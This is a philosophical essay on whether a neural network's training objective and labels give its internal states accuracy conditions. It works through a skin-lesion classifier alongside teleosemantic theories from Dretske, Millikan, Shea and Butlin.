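# Training Objectives and Labels as a Source of Accuracy Conditions for Neural Network Representations

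## What accuracy conditions are, and what happens when a network is trained

A representation stands for something, accurately or inaccurately. A road map stands for a stretch of country, and it is accurate only if the roads run where its lines run. In philosophy, a representation's accuracy condition is the way things must be for it to be accurate, and its representational content is what it represents, or represents to be the case. Perceptions have accuracy conditions too. As Rescorla explains in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), if someone sees an object as a green cube, the perception is accurate only if the object is green and cubical. If the object is blue, the perception misrepresents it, because the accuracy condition does not hold.

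Engineers who build artificial neural networks also talk of representations. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, which pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections called weights. Each input produces a pattern of values in the units between input and output, and this pattern is an internal state of the network. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that in machine learning "representation" usually means an internal encoding that a model can use for some operation. Cognitive scientists usually mean more than this, and posit states inside a human, animal or artificial system that stand for other things, often things outside it, as Martínez (2025) describes in *Mental Representation*. A pattern of numbers has no accuracy condition by itself, so something has to supply one, and one candidate is the training that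 produced the pattern.

Suppose a hospital trains a network on photographs of skin lesions, each labelled malignant or benign by a dermatologist. The trained network takes a new photograph and outputs a probability that the lesion is malignant. An engineer then finds an internal state, M, that becomes active for most of the images labelled malignant and few of the others. M also becomes active for a new patient's photograph, which shows a dark, ragged-edged mole. A dermatologist looks at the same photograph and calls the mole malignant, but a biopsy shows that it is benign.

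Whether M is accurate depends on what, if anything, it is about. If M is about malignancy, it is inaccurate. If it is about the verdict a dermatologist would give, or about dark patches with ragged edges, it is accurate. M may also not be about anything, in which case the hospital's instrument gave an unhelpful result, but M itself is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

### Why carrying information is not enough

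M carries information about the labels. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs are labelled malignant, and that M becomes active for 92 of those and for 54 of the 900 labelled benign. A photograph chosen at random has a 10 per cent chance of being labelled malignant, but among the 146 photographs that activate M, the chance is 63 per cent. Carrying information is only a matter of correlation, in which finding one thing raises or lowers the probability of another.

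Many things carry information even though no one would credit them with the kind of representations that minds have. Tree rings carry information about the tree's age, the height of the mercury in a thermometer about temperature, and a person's heart rate about excitement. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, treat carrying information as the least restrictive sense in which scientists use the word "representation". They find this usage fairly common in machine learning, where any layer of a network counts as representing its input. They do not consider it a mistake, since it lets researchers compare the mathematical properties of different encodings without first settling a philosophical dispute.

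The loose usage does not allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire and a certain kind of spot means measles. If there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Similarly, if a tree grew no ring in one very bad season, someone who counts its rings will get its age wrong, but the tree has made no error. The mercury in a thermometer lying in direct sun stands at exactly the height that its own temperature dictates, and the reading is wrong only because people use the thermometer to measure the temperature of the air.

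Baker and colleagues describe a case where the missing notion clearly matters. Two people look at the same scene, one of them through prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for an object that lies to the right, and a natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the statistical dependence between scene and internal state is equally strong in both people, so we cannot tell from a measure of information which of them is in error. The same difficulty arises with the 54 benign photographs that activate M. They lower the correlation between M and the label, but the correlation does not make M's response to any one of them a mistake.

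A state also carries information about too many things for that information to settle what the state is about. M correlates with the label malignant, and therefore also with dark pixels and irregular borders. If clinics tend to lay a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, M may well correlate with rulers. Philosophers call a sharper version of this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it, and that dogs usually cause a certain state in someone's brain. If a fox causes that state one foggy evening, we want to say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But the fox is now among the causes, so on this theory the state means "dog or fox" and was accurate. The same reasoning applies to any apparent error, so the theory leaves no room for misrepresentation.

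For these reasons, philosophers often treat the capacity for misrepresentation as the test of genuine representation (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a repair that much later work builds on. On his account, a state represents something if it has the *function* of carrying information about that thing. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can misrepresent.

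### Evolved function: the toad

In animals, functions usually come from natural selection, and a trait's function in this sense is the effect for which selection kept it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, which is why it counts as defective. Theories that derive representational content from functions are called teleosemantics.

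Their favourite test case is how frogs and toads catch prey. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) describes the toad's version. When an earthworm comes into view, neurons called T5.2 cells fire in the toad's optic tectum, a visual centre of the midbrain, and the toad goes for the worm. The cells respond to shape in relation to movement. A thin strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, as a worm does, triggers prey-catching, but the same strip turned at right angles to its path mostly doesn't. The cells also fire for a distasteful red earthworm that is not toad prey, and an experimenter can make them fire with an electrode.

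Most philosophers who discuss the toad agree that the firing represents something and that it can misfire. They disagree about what it represents, and so about which firings are errors. Ruth Millikan's answer for the frog is "frog food". Snapping did ancestral frogs good only when there was food in front of them, so the presence of food is the condition that explains why the mechanism survived. Karen Neander's answer is closer to "something small, dark and moving", or, for the toad, something worm-shaped. Her reason is that the visual system has no sensitivity to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The two answers sort the same events differently:

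| What makes the T5.2 cells fire | If the content is "prey" | If the content is "worm-like moving shape" |
|---|---|---|
| An edible earthworm | Accurate | Accurate |
| A distasteful red worm | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| An electrode, with nothing in view | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

Collier accepts both contents. "Worm-like" explains how the toad's visual circuit processes what reaches the eye, and "prey" explains why snapping is an appropriate response. This reasonably describes what scientists need to explain about the toad, but it leaves no single answer to whether the toad was wrong about the red worm.

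On this approach, how often a representation succeeds matters little. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines vervet monkeys so cautious that most of their eagle alarms are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. He argues that the call still means "eagle", because the benefit that sustains it arises only when there is an eagle. If something similar holds for networks, we cannot infer M's content from how often M is correct. Papineau, Dretske and others also hold that learning can establish functions, as evolution does, which makes it tempting to extend the idea to a network that natural selection did not shape.

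### Environmental statistics: the Bayesian estimate

Vision scientists often use a different resource, the statistics of the environment in which perception works. The light that reaches the eye is ambiguous, since the same shading may come from a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. On the Bayesian view, the visual system resolves the ambiguity by combining the sensory evidence with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world before the evidence comes in. One such prior favours light from overhead. It works well in most surroundings, but Rescorla notes that it tends to produce inaccurate estimates of shape when the light comes from below.

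The arithmetic is easiest to see in an example from hearing, which Ma, Körding and Goldreich use in *Bayesian models of perception and action*. A listener faces a screen with a row of loudspeakers hidden behind it and has to judge where a tone came from. Let the tones come most often from straight ahead, 0 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees; a listener who has learned this has it as a prior. On one trial the ears and brain deliver a noisy measurement of 20 degrees to the right, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The best estimate is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior mean:

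estimate = *w* × measurement + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

The weight *w* depends on precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. The measurement has a precision of 1/25, or 0.04, and the prior 1/100, or 0.01. So *w* is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16 degrees. The prior therefore moves the estimate 4 degrees towards the centre.

Sixteen degrees is the best single guess in the sense that it minimizes the expected squared error given these statistics. But if the tone came from the loudspeaker at 20 degrees, the guess is wrong by 4 degrees, even though the listener used the evidence perfectly.

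The word "wrong" here assumes that the estimate is about the loudspeaker's position, which the calculation does not establish. That position is a distal quantity, a fact about the thing in the world that caused the sound. The proximal stimulus, which is what reaches the ears, is a pair of pressure waves. The numbers 0, 10, 20 and 5 could equally be centimetres in an estimate of an object's height, and the answer would still be 16. Rescorla makes the same observation about the probability curves in published models. A curve that describes expectations about speed could equally describe expectations about size or distance, and one has to read the text around the formula to learn which. The modeller decides this at the outset by specifying which state of the world the observer has to infer. Bayesian perceptual psychology, in Rescorla's words, "assumes that the perceptual system represents distal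 properties".

Rescorla thinks the assumption is justified because models that make it explain a wide range of illusions and biases. Their success is a good reason to believe that perceptual states are about distal things, but it does not explain what makes them about those things. The statistics determine which estimate of a given quantity is best, but something else has to determine which quantity is being estimated. Likewise, even if a network trained on a hundred thousand lesion photographs is an excellent estimator, it can still be unclear what it estimates.

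### What happens in training

In the hospital's case, each training example is a photograph with a label. The computer stores the photograph as a list of numbers, about 150,000 for a colour picture 224 pixels on a side, and the label as 1 for malignant or 0 for benign. The network's weights start as more or less random numbers.

The program feeds in one photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple rule (for instance, replacing any negative total with zero) and passes the outcome to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, a number between 0 and 1 that the hospital reads as the probability of malignancy. While the weights are random, this number is useless as an estimate. Suppose it is 0.30 and the photograph is labelled malignant.

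Next the program computes the loss, a score for how badly the output fits the label. A common formula for this kind of task is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the label. Here that is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. A probability of 0.99 would have given a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 would have given about 4.6, so the formula gives a high loss to confident mistakes.

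The program then calculates, for each of the network's weights, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. There may be millions of weights, and the program changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network might now give 0.34 for the same photograph, for a loss of about 1.08. In practice, the program averages these calculations over a batch of photographs before each change. It repeats the cycle many thousands of times, going through the whole collection repeatedly, until the loss stops falling usefully. The engineers then freeze the weights. When the hospital uses the network on new patients, these weights turn each photograph into an output, and nobody computes a loss.

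The loss formula takes only an output and a label, so the program never checks M against anything. M takes shape because changes to the weights leading into and out of it helped lower the loss. The calculation uses only pixel values and the labels that dermatologists assigned, not the patient's skin.

The hospital's method is supervised learning, in which each example comes with a label, usually from a person. In self-supervised learning, the program takes the right answer from the data. It hides the next word of a text or a patch of an image, and the loss measures how well the network predicts the hidden part. Landau and Keren identify such objectives as the basis of large language models. In reinforcement learning, an input need not have a right answer. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, as a game-playing program might for a win, and training adjusts the weights so that later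 actions bring higher rewards.

### Two questions about M

Whether M was wrong about the patient's mole depends on two questions. The first is whether training sets a standard of accuracy for M at all. A sceptic can hold that training shaped M much as the seasons shape tree rings. On this view, the history explains why M correlates with the labels but provides no sense in which M could fail. A more hopeful reply is that training kept the weights behind M because of what M contributed, much as selection kept the toad's T5.2 cells, and that this kind of history gives M a function. The second question is what M is accurate or inaccurate about, if a standard exists. The candidates include the pattern in the photograph, the training images, the dermatologists' verdicts and the disease.

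The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories draws the same distinction for minds in general, between what makes a state a representation and what gives it one content rather than another, and notes that the debate has tended to concentrate on content. It helps to keep the questions apart because philosophers who agree that the toad's cells can misfire still dispute whether they misfire at a red worm. But the answers constrain each other. To show that M can be in error, we have to describe a case of error, and no case counts as one until M has some particular content. The biopsy proves that the mole was benign, but this is evidence of a mistake by M only if M was about malignancy.

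## How training could give an internal state a function

Natural selection never acted on M, the state that becomes active for most of the photographs labelled malignant. If M has a function, M owes it to training. The argument that training can supply one runs as follows:

1. Training keeps certain weights because of their effect on the loss.
2. Whatever a process keeps because of an effect acquires the function of having that effect.
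3. Some internal states helped to lower the loss because they carried information about something, X.
4. These states therefore have the function of carrying information about X.
5. A state with this function misrepresents when it occurs and X is absent.

The first premise is about weights, but the third is about M. A weight is a stored number that lasts as long as the network does, whereas M is a temporary pattern that occurs when the network processes certain photographs. Training can keep only an arrangement of weights that produces M for those photographs and lets M affect the output. The argument also does not specify X. If it works, it shows that M can be wrong about something, but not whether that thing is a disease, a verdict or a ragged edge.

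### Recruiting an indicator

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives an account of how a state that carries information can come to have the function of carrying it. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, introduce this account with a thermostat that someone has wired to a garage door. On a warm afternoon, the rising temperature bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the motor that opens the door. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause. It doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house. That would be a structuring cause, which explains why the parts are arranged this way.

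Dretske holds that the information a state carries can be a structuring cause. For example, suppose a rat is in a cage with a lever and a light, and pressing the lever brings food only while the light is on. Before any training, some state C in the rat's brain already correlates with the light but does not make the rat press anything. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on and gets food, and over many trials C comes to cause pressing. If the food had not depended on the light, C would not have gained this control. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited C as a cause of movement because of what C indicates, and C "acquires, thereby, the function of indicating" the light. If C later occurs in the dark, it fails to perform that function.

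Lockery and Stich concluded that this picture fits well with what neuroscientists knew about conditioning in simple animals but is a poor model of human belief. The argument about M requires only the modest notion.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, restates Dretske's account as three conditions. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output when in that state, and the learning must happen partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, it pecks, the pellets taste good, and the link between the state and pecking grows stronger. Butlin then applies the conditions to AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity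 in AlexNet may come to correlate with pictures of pandas. Weights that make this pattern cause the output "panda" tend to survive further training because they bring the output closer to the label, so AlexNet also meets the conditions.

The hospital's network shows how literally the third condition can hold. Let M be 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be the weight on a connection from M to the output. With the loss formula described earlier, and the usual S-shaped rule for turning a total into a probability, each photograph pushes *v* by an amount proportional to

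(label − output) × M

Suppose M already responds as it did in the earlier example, to 92 photographs labelled malignant and 54 labelled benign, and the output is still 0.5 for every photograph. Each of the 92 pushes *v* up by 0.5 and each of the 54 pushes it down by 0.5, a net push of 19 upwards. Photographs that leave M inactive have no effect on *v*. If M had responded to 73 of each kind, the pushes would have cancelled and *v* would not have grown. With everything else held fixed, *v* rises until the output for photographs that activate M reaches 0.63, the proportion of them labelled malignant. The correlation between M and the label is therefore part of why M now influences the output.

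The rat's state C existed before the rat learned anything, but training also builds M by changing the weights that lead into it. This difference hardly weakens the case that M has a function, because it makes M more like the toad's T5.2 cells, whose sensitivity and connections both come from natural selection.

Butlin brings up AlexNet as an objection. Dretske meant his conditions to mark out agents, and Butlin thinks it plain that an image classifier is not one. What it lacks, he argues, is the kind of learning that reinforcement learning provides. There the system's action helps to determine what it meets next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture follows. His example is DQN, which learned to play Atari games with the game score as its reward. DQN estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. After acting, it corrects the estimate by

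reward + discount × (value of the best next action) − present estimate

Suppose a move earns no points but leads to a position where the best action has a value of 10. With a discount of 0.9 and a current estimate of 2 for the move, the correction is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the system comes to favour the move because of what it leads to. Butlin holds that this sensitivity to later consequences is what gives a system goals. By that standard, AlexNet has no goals. But he also holds that supervised learning confers functions, because it preserves weight combinations that have the right effects. A heart, for example, has a function without pursuing a goal. M needs only a function, so the contrast with reinforcement learning does not count against it.

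### Shea's task functions

The premise that a thing gains a function by being kept for an effect is too broad as it stands. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed something close to it in 1973, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Critics responded with the example of a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the escaping gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Similarly, a small rock in a stream may stay in place because it props up a larger rock that pins it down, but propping up the larger rock is not its function.

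Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, keeps Wright's backward-looking idea and narrows it. He does so for the sake of explaining representation, and does not offer an analysis of biological function in general. His account has three definitions:

- An outcome is a **robust outcome function** of a system if the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
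- It is a **stabilised function** if producing it has contributed systematically to one of three things: the evolutionary success of such systems; the system's disposition to produce it, through learning; or, where the system is an organism, its own survival.
- It is a **task function** if it is a robust outcome function and is also either a stabilised function or something that a designer intended the system to produce.

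A squirrel that raids a bird feeder, recovering from slips and gusts of wind along the way, achieves a robust outcome. A ball that constantly shakes itself will also end up at the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea does not count this as a robust outcome because the ball responds to no input. He argues that the two requirements belong together because they usually occur together in nature. Learning and evolution make outcomes robust, and the outcomes an animal achieves robustly are seldom accidents.

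He illustrates the definitions with a toy machine that moves along a line. It has two internal registers: *r*, which correlates with the machine's distance from the start of the line, and *t*, which holds a fixed value. The machine subtracts *r* from *t*, and the difference sets the speed and direction of its wheels. If *t* is 10 and the machine is at 4, the difference is 6, so it drives forwards and stops at 10, where the difference is zero. If someone pushes it to 13, the difference is −3 and it drives back. The machine therefore reaches position 10 robustly, but nothing described so far makes reaching 10 its function.

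Shea then puts a power source at 10 and supposes that the machine needs to recharge. He also lets *t* change at random from time to time until the machine happens to reach the power source, where recharging fixes *t* at its current value. Reaching 10 is now a stabilised function, because having reached 10 in the past explains why the machine is disposed to go there. If a fault makes *r* read 3 too high, the machine will stop at 7 and run down. We can now call this a failure and explain it by saying that *r* misrepresented the machine's position.

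The version in which the machine learns applies to M, since Shea reserves survival as a source of functions for organisms. In the hospital's network, learning stabilised outputs that fit the label. The network produces such outputs for many different photographs, and it does so robustly if it copes with other cameras, lighting and clinics. Robustness comes in degrees on Shea's account, so the case for a task function would be weaker if the network worked only with one clinic's camera.

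On Shea's account, an outcome close to the target can also stabilise a disposition, if being close makes the system more likely to reach the target later. An output that moves from 0.30 to 0.34 when the label is 1 seems to be such an outcome. Training could therefore count as shaping the weights through success, even though the output almost never equals the label. However, Shea assigns task functions to whole systems, so how M gets a function from the network's task needs separate treatment.

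### Does gradient descent keep anything?

The word "keeps" in the argument suggests a choice among alternatives. In natural selection, long-beaked and short-beaked finches both exist, and one kind leaves more offspring. The hospital's training program uses gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of weights and never creates rival sets to reject. One could therefore say that training only altered the weights until it stopped and never kept anything.

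Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the view that large language models have representations by comparing training to evolution. They argue that training retains the weight configurations that reduce prediction error, much as evolution retains traits that improve fitness, and that a configuration's function depends on its role in lowering the loss. They concede that mutation is random while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss, but think this difference is irrelevant because both are optimisation processes, and an optimisation process creates a goal and with it a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of that goal. This reply seems too quick, because having a function must require more than being the result of optimisation. A stone rolling into a valley also ends up at a low point, and the same mathematics can describe its path,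 but the stone does not acquire the function of being low.

One could look for the missing alternatives in the network's random starting weights. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats these weights as the variation, and says that gradient descent amplifies beneficial patterns among them while diminishing others. But sorting through a fixed stock is a weak form of selection. Sieving gravel, for example, separates out the smallest stones without making any stone smaller. Training does more than sort, because it changes the weights repeatedly and each change builds on the last.

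Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, contrasts the sieve with a process that he thinks can produce adaptations without a population or reproduction. On his definition, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles recent ones in how long it lasts. His model is a single combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years for a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected wait is about ten minutes.

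Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, and they fit two of his conditions well. Successive sets of weights differ only slightly, and weights that yield a low loss change more slowly than others because the push on *v* shrinks as the output approaches the label. When a photograph's label is 1, the push is proportional to 0.70 if the output is 0.30, but to 0.01 if the output is 0.99. The condition of random variation is harder to meet, since the program calculates each step. Chance enters only through the starting weights and how photographs are drawn into batches.

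A result about a training method that does use random changes helps show how much this matters. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analyse a program that changes all the weights of one network by small random amounts. The program keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ), where β sets the strictness of the test, and otherwise restores the old weights. They prove that as the random changes become very small, the weights follow gradient descent with added noise. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a random change.

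Suppose a network has a single weight, with β = 10 and σ = 0.01, and raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01. The program keeps a change like that about 90 per cent of the time, since e^(−0.1) is about 0.90, and always keeps a change that lowers the loss. This bias moves the weight down by about 0.0005 per step on average, as gradient descent would with a learning rate of 0.0005. Whitelam and colleagues stress that this correspondence needs only one network.

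This makes it harder to grant functions to a network trained by random change and rejection but deny them to one trained by gradient descent. The two methods lead on average to the same weights, and do so because of the same facts about the loss. One could still distinguish them by their histories, since the rejected changes were actually made and did worse, whereas gradient descent only calculates which changes would do worse. But it is hard to see why that difference should matter to whether a network's states have functions.

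Biologists' own equations point in the same direction. Russell Lande's equation for the evolution of a population's average trait says that the average moves in the direction in which the logarithm of mean fitness rises, at a rate that depends on how much heritable variation the population contains. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes this as literally gradient ascent. It also reports the general law that Steven Frank derived in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025):

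Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the weights or traits, *f* the force driving the change, *b* a bias and ξ noise. The metric *M* (distinct from the state M) scales and redirects the force. In Lande's equation *M* is the population's heritable variation, while in plain gradient descent it is the learning rate the engineer sets. Because the two equations share this form, we should not treat the calculated steps of gradient descent as wholly unlike selection. But Frank's law also covers Newton's method, a standard numerical procedure, and Bayesian updating, so a process can fit the law without giving anything a function.

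Justin Garson's theory of function poses a more demanding test. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson 2016) drops the requirement of reproduction. It is enough that an activity helped its bearer last longer than others in a population. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) explains that a population consists of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. One network in training is not a population of networks, but the connections inside it may come closer to being a population. Suppose that a unit responding to rulers becomes active for the same 146 photographs as M, and that its connection has already brought the output for them to 0.63. The net push on M's connection is then zero, because the ruler unit has already removed the error that would have made M's connection grow. The connections compete in that sense, but the losing connection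 keeps a small weight and does not disappear, as an animal or a synapse can. Garson's conditions could therefore be read as either met or unmet here.

It seems better not to rest the argument on this, because animals learn from feedback without producing competing copies of themselves, and Shea's machine acquires its function with one body and one register. In both cases, the effects of a disposition explain why the system still has it. The same is true of training if we restate the first premise slightly to say that the program changes weights a lot when their effect on the output is bad and hardly at all when it is good, and that this is why the final weights are what they are. The restated premise also answers the sceptic who compared M to a tree ring. How well a ring's width recorded the season has no effect on later rings, whereas M's past contribution to the output helped determine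 whether the network would go on producing M. Butlin adds that learning processes themselves always have functions, from evolution or from design, unlike rolling stones and leaking hoses.

Timothy Schroeder's theory, described in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023), holds that functions come from regulation and need no past selection. A system that can detect whether it has reached a goal state, and correct itself until it has, gives functions to the parts it regulates. On this theory, a visual state represents prey only if the system that produces it is disposed to change the state when there is no prey. The hospital's network had something like this disposition in training, but the engineers froze the weights, and nothing in the clinic now corrects M. On Schroeder's view, M would therefore have lost its function when the hospital began to rely on it.

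Hundertmark objects that the states of animals in bad conditions would lose their contents in the same way. Darkness or a blindfold stops a visual system from correcting itself, but surely does not leave its states without content. Schroeder could reply that only correction under standard conditions counts, but Hundertmark argues that the most plausible account of which conditions are standard appeals to past selection or design. Both points apply to a frozen network. If M can be wrong about a new patient, past feedback must be able to set a standard that still applies after the feedback ends. Butlin takes this view of frozen systems, whose outputs still result from their past learning.

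### A chance match and an exact copy

If functions depend on history, two networks with the same weights can differ in function. A fault could fill a new computer's memory with random numbers that happen to match the weights of the hospital's network. For any photograph, the two networks would go through the same internal states and give the same output. The accidental network would have a state just like M, and that state would carry the same information about the same things. On a benign mole with ragged edges, both networks would give a high probability of malignancy.

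A well-known example from philosophy is Swampman, a perfect replica of a living person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On most function-based theories, Swampman has no thoughts about anything, which critics regard as absurd. Shea accepts part of this result and argues that it is less strange than it sounds. He imagines two monkeys that form by chance in a swamp. One reaches for the grapes it sees, while the other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. He holds that when the monkeys first form, there is no real sense in which the first is getting it right and the second is getting it wrong. On his view, a standard exists only once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, because by then its reaching has helped to keep it alive and has become a target of learning.

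Shea admits that this appeals to intuition, but he also supports it with an argument about explanation. When a system with the right history succeeds, its internal parts and their correlations with the world explain how it succeeds, and its history explains why it has parts suited to succeeding. Swamp systems and the accidental network both lack the second explanation, so on Shea's account the network's counterpart of M is neither accurate nor inaccurate about the mole.

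Possible future training does not single out a function for the accidental network's M, because whether M would lower the loss depends on the labels. The same weights that give a low loss on the dermatologists' labels would give a very high one if every label were reversed. Shea makes the same objection to forward-looking theories in biology. Too many effects would be useful in some circumstances or other, and only what actually happened can narrow them down.

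On Shea's account, Swampman begins to acquire contents as soon as he learns and feeds himself, whereas older function-based theories deny him contents even after a full life because he has no evolutionary past. Egan (2020), who otherwise criticises the account, calls this a welcome result in *Content is pragmatic*. The accidental network would not acquire contents in this way if the hospital used it with its weights frozen, however many patients it classified correctly. It is not an organism, so running without trouble does not stabilise anything, and no feedback reaches its weights. Someone would have to train it or adopt it for a purpose, which brings in people's intentions.

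If an untrained network's outputs already fit the labels, training would hardly change its weights. But the feedback would have changed them if the outputs had been poor, so it would now be part of the reason the weights stayed as they were. A short course of training could therefore give the network's states accuracy conditions while leaving the network nearly unchanged. Someone who finds this incredible has a reason to reject the premise that a state's function depends on its history. Shea can reply that stabilisation comes in degrees, and that a function with so little history explains little.

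Engineers normally save a trained network's weights to a file and load exact copies onto other machines, and hospitals and the public use those copies. If only the machine that went through training had functions, almost no network in use would have any. But a copy has its weights because the original's weights led to good outputs in training, not by accident. We can therefore explain both how the copy performs its task and why it suits that task.

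Shea's definitions can accommodate this with some interpretation. His wording about learning suggests changes within one individual, and the copy itself never learned anything. But he also says that the system with a function can be a lineage, and he means his evolutionary clause to cover culturally transmitted traits. If the engineers trained several networks and copied the one that classified best, the copies meet that clause fairly literally, since the process involved variants, copying and differential success. Butlin's account raises a similar question, because he attributes agency to particular implementations and not to the algorithm they run. Yet he requires only that an implementation's outputs result from a process that includes learning, and a copy's outputs meet that requirement.

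Only the copied network can malfunction. Suppose a transmission error changes some weights, so that the second hospital's network enters M for ordinary freckles. On Shea's account, a system can have a task function that it can no longer perform, so the copy is now defective, like a diseased heart. The same change to the accidental network would produce another accidental network that responds to different photographs, and it would not be defective because it would have no function.

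## Which internal states the standard reaches

The hospital's network may have a task because training kept weights whose outputs fitted the labels, but the loss never scored M itself. If M has an accuracy condition, that condition must come from M's role in producing the output.

### How an error at the output changes a unit inside

The training program finds each weight's effect on the loss by backpropagation, which relies on the chain rule from calculus. Under this rule, if one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, the rate at which the third changes with the first is the product of the two separate rates.

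Suppose that a tiny network receives two numbers for a photograph: 1 for the raggedness of the lesion's border and 0.5 for its darkness. It has two internal units, A and B, which multiply these inputs by their weights and add the results:

| Unit | Weight from raggedness | Weight from darkness | Activity | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

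The output unit multiplies each activity by the weight in the last column, adds the results and subtracts a constant of 1.5. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, which the S-shaped rule turns into a probability of 0.5. The label is 1, so the output is 0.5 too low. By the chain rule, the push on a weight leading into A or B is

(label − output) × the unit's weight to the output × the input

The push on A's raggedness weight is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, and the push on its darkness weight is 0.5. The pushes on B's weights are −0.25 and −0.125, which are negative because B's activity lowers the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's weights become 0.7 and 0.85 and its activity rises to 1.125, while B's activity falls to about 0.97. If the program changes no other weights, the output rises to about 0.57. In a deeper network, the program carries the same calculation back through every layer.

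The program therefore made A more active for this photograph because A's activity raises the output and the output was too low. If the label had been 0, every adjustment would have had the opposite sign. So for each training photograph the network gets wrong, A's activity should have been either higher or lower. This begins to set a standard for an internal unit, but it falls short of an accuracy condition in several ways.

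The direction in which a label pushes A's activity depends on the rest of the network. If A's weight to the output were −2, a malignant label would push A's activity down. When the output is already right, the label doesn't push A's activity at all, whatever A is doing. A might be highly active for a benign mole while B cancels its effect, and the loss would be low. There is also no correct amount of activity for A, because doubling the weights into A and halving its weight to the output would double its activity and leave every output the same. Finally, the calculation uses the number 1 in the same way whether that number measures a ragged border or something else that happens to accompany ragged borders.

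In *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning*, Balduzzi (2015) describes backpropagation as a game whose players adjust their own weights to improve a shared objective. He defines a representation as a function that optimisation has selected, and judges its accuracy against the ideal solution to the same problem. This works for the network's outputs, which we could compare with those of the best possible classifier. It works less well for a hidden unit A, because if A exchanged all its connections with another hidden unit B, the network would be equally good but A would do B's job. The players in Balduzzi's game can also be single units, layers or whole networks, so backpropagation does not determine which internal items should have contents.

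### Shea's condition

Shea proposes that, in a system with a task function, an internal state represents the condition whose correlation with that state figures directly in a causal explanation of how the system performs its task. He calls this correlation "unmediated explanatory information". The explanation has to show how learning stabilised the task's outcome, how the system achieves that outcome across varied conditions, or both. Unlike Dretske's account of recruitment, Shea's does not require the correlation to exist before learning starts. He mentions artificial networks as systems in which correlations and behaviour develop together.

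The word "unmediated" excludes correlations that explain success only with the help of a further correlation. In Shea's example of a machine that moves along a line, the register *r* correlates with the machine's distance from the start. If light falls on the workbench from one side, *r* also correlates with the brightness at the machine's position. But brightness helps explain how the machine reaches the power source only if we add that brightness varies with distance, so *r* represents distance. Shea accepts that this test does not fully settle what a register represents. The register *t* could equally represent the location of the power source or of a place worth reaching, since nothing in the machine's history distinguishes the two.

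He also offers a fallible test, which picks out the condition whose correlation with the state would most improve performance if it were stronger and most harm performance if it were weaker. Suppose the output of the hospital's network simply follows M, which is active for 92 of the 100 photographs labelled malignant and 54 of the 900 labelled benign. The output then agrees with 938 of the 1,000 labels, and it would agree with all of them if M matched the label perfectly. If rulers appear in 80 of the malignant photographs and 60 of the benign ones, and M matched the presence of a ruler perfectly, the output would agree with only 80 + 840 = 920 labels. Rulers are therefore a poor candidate for what M is about.

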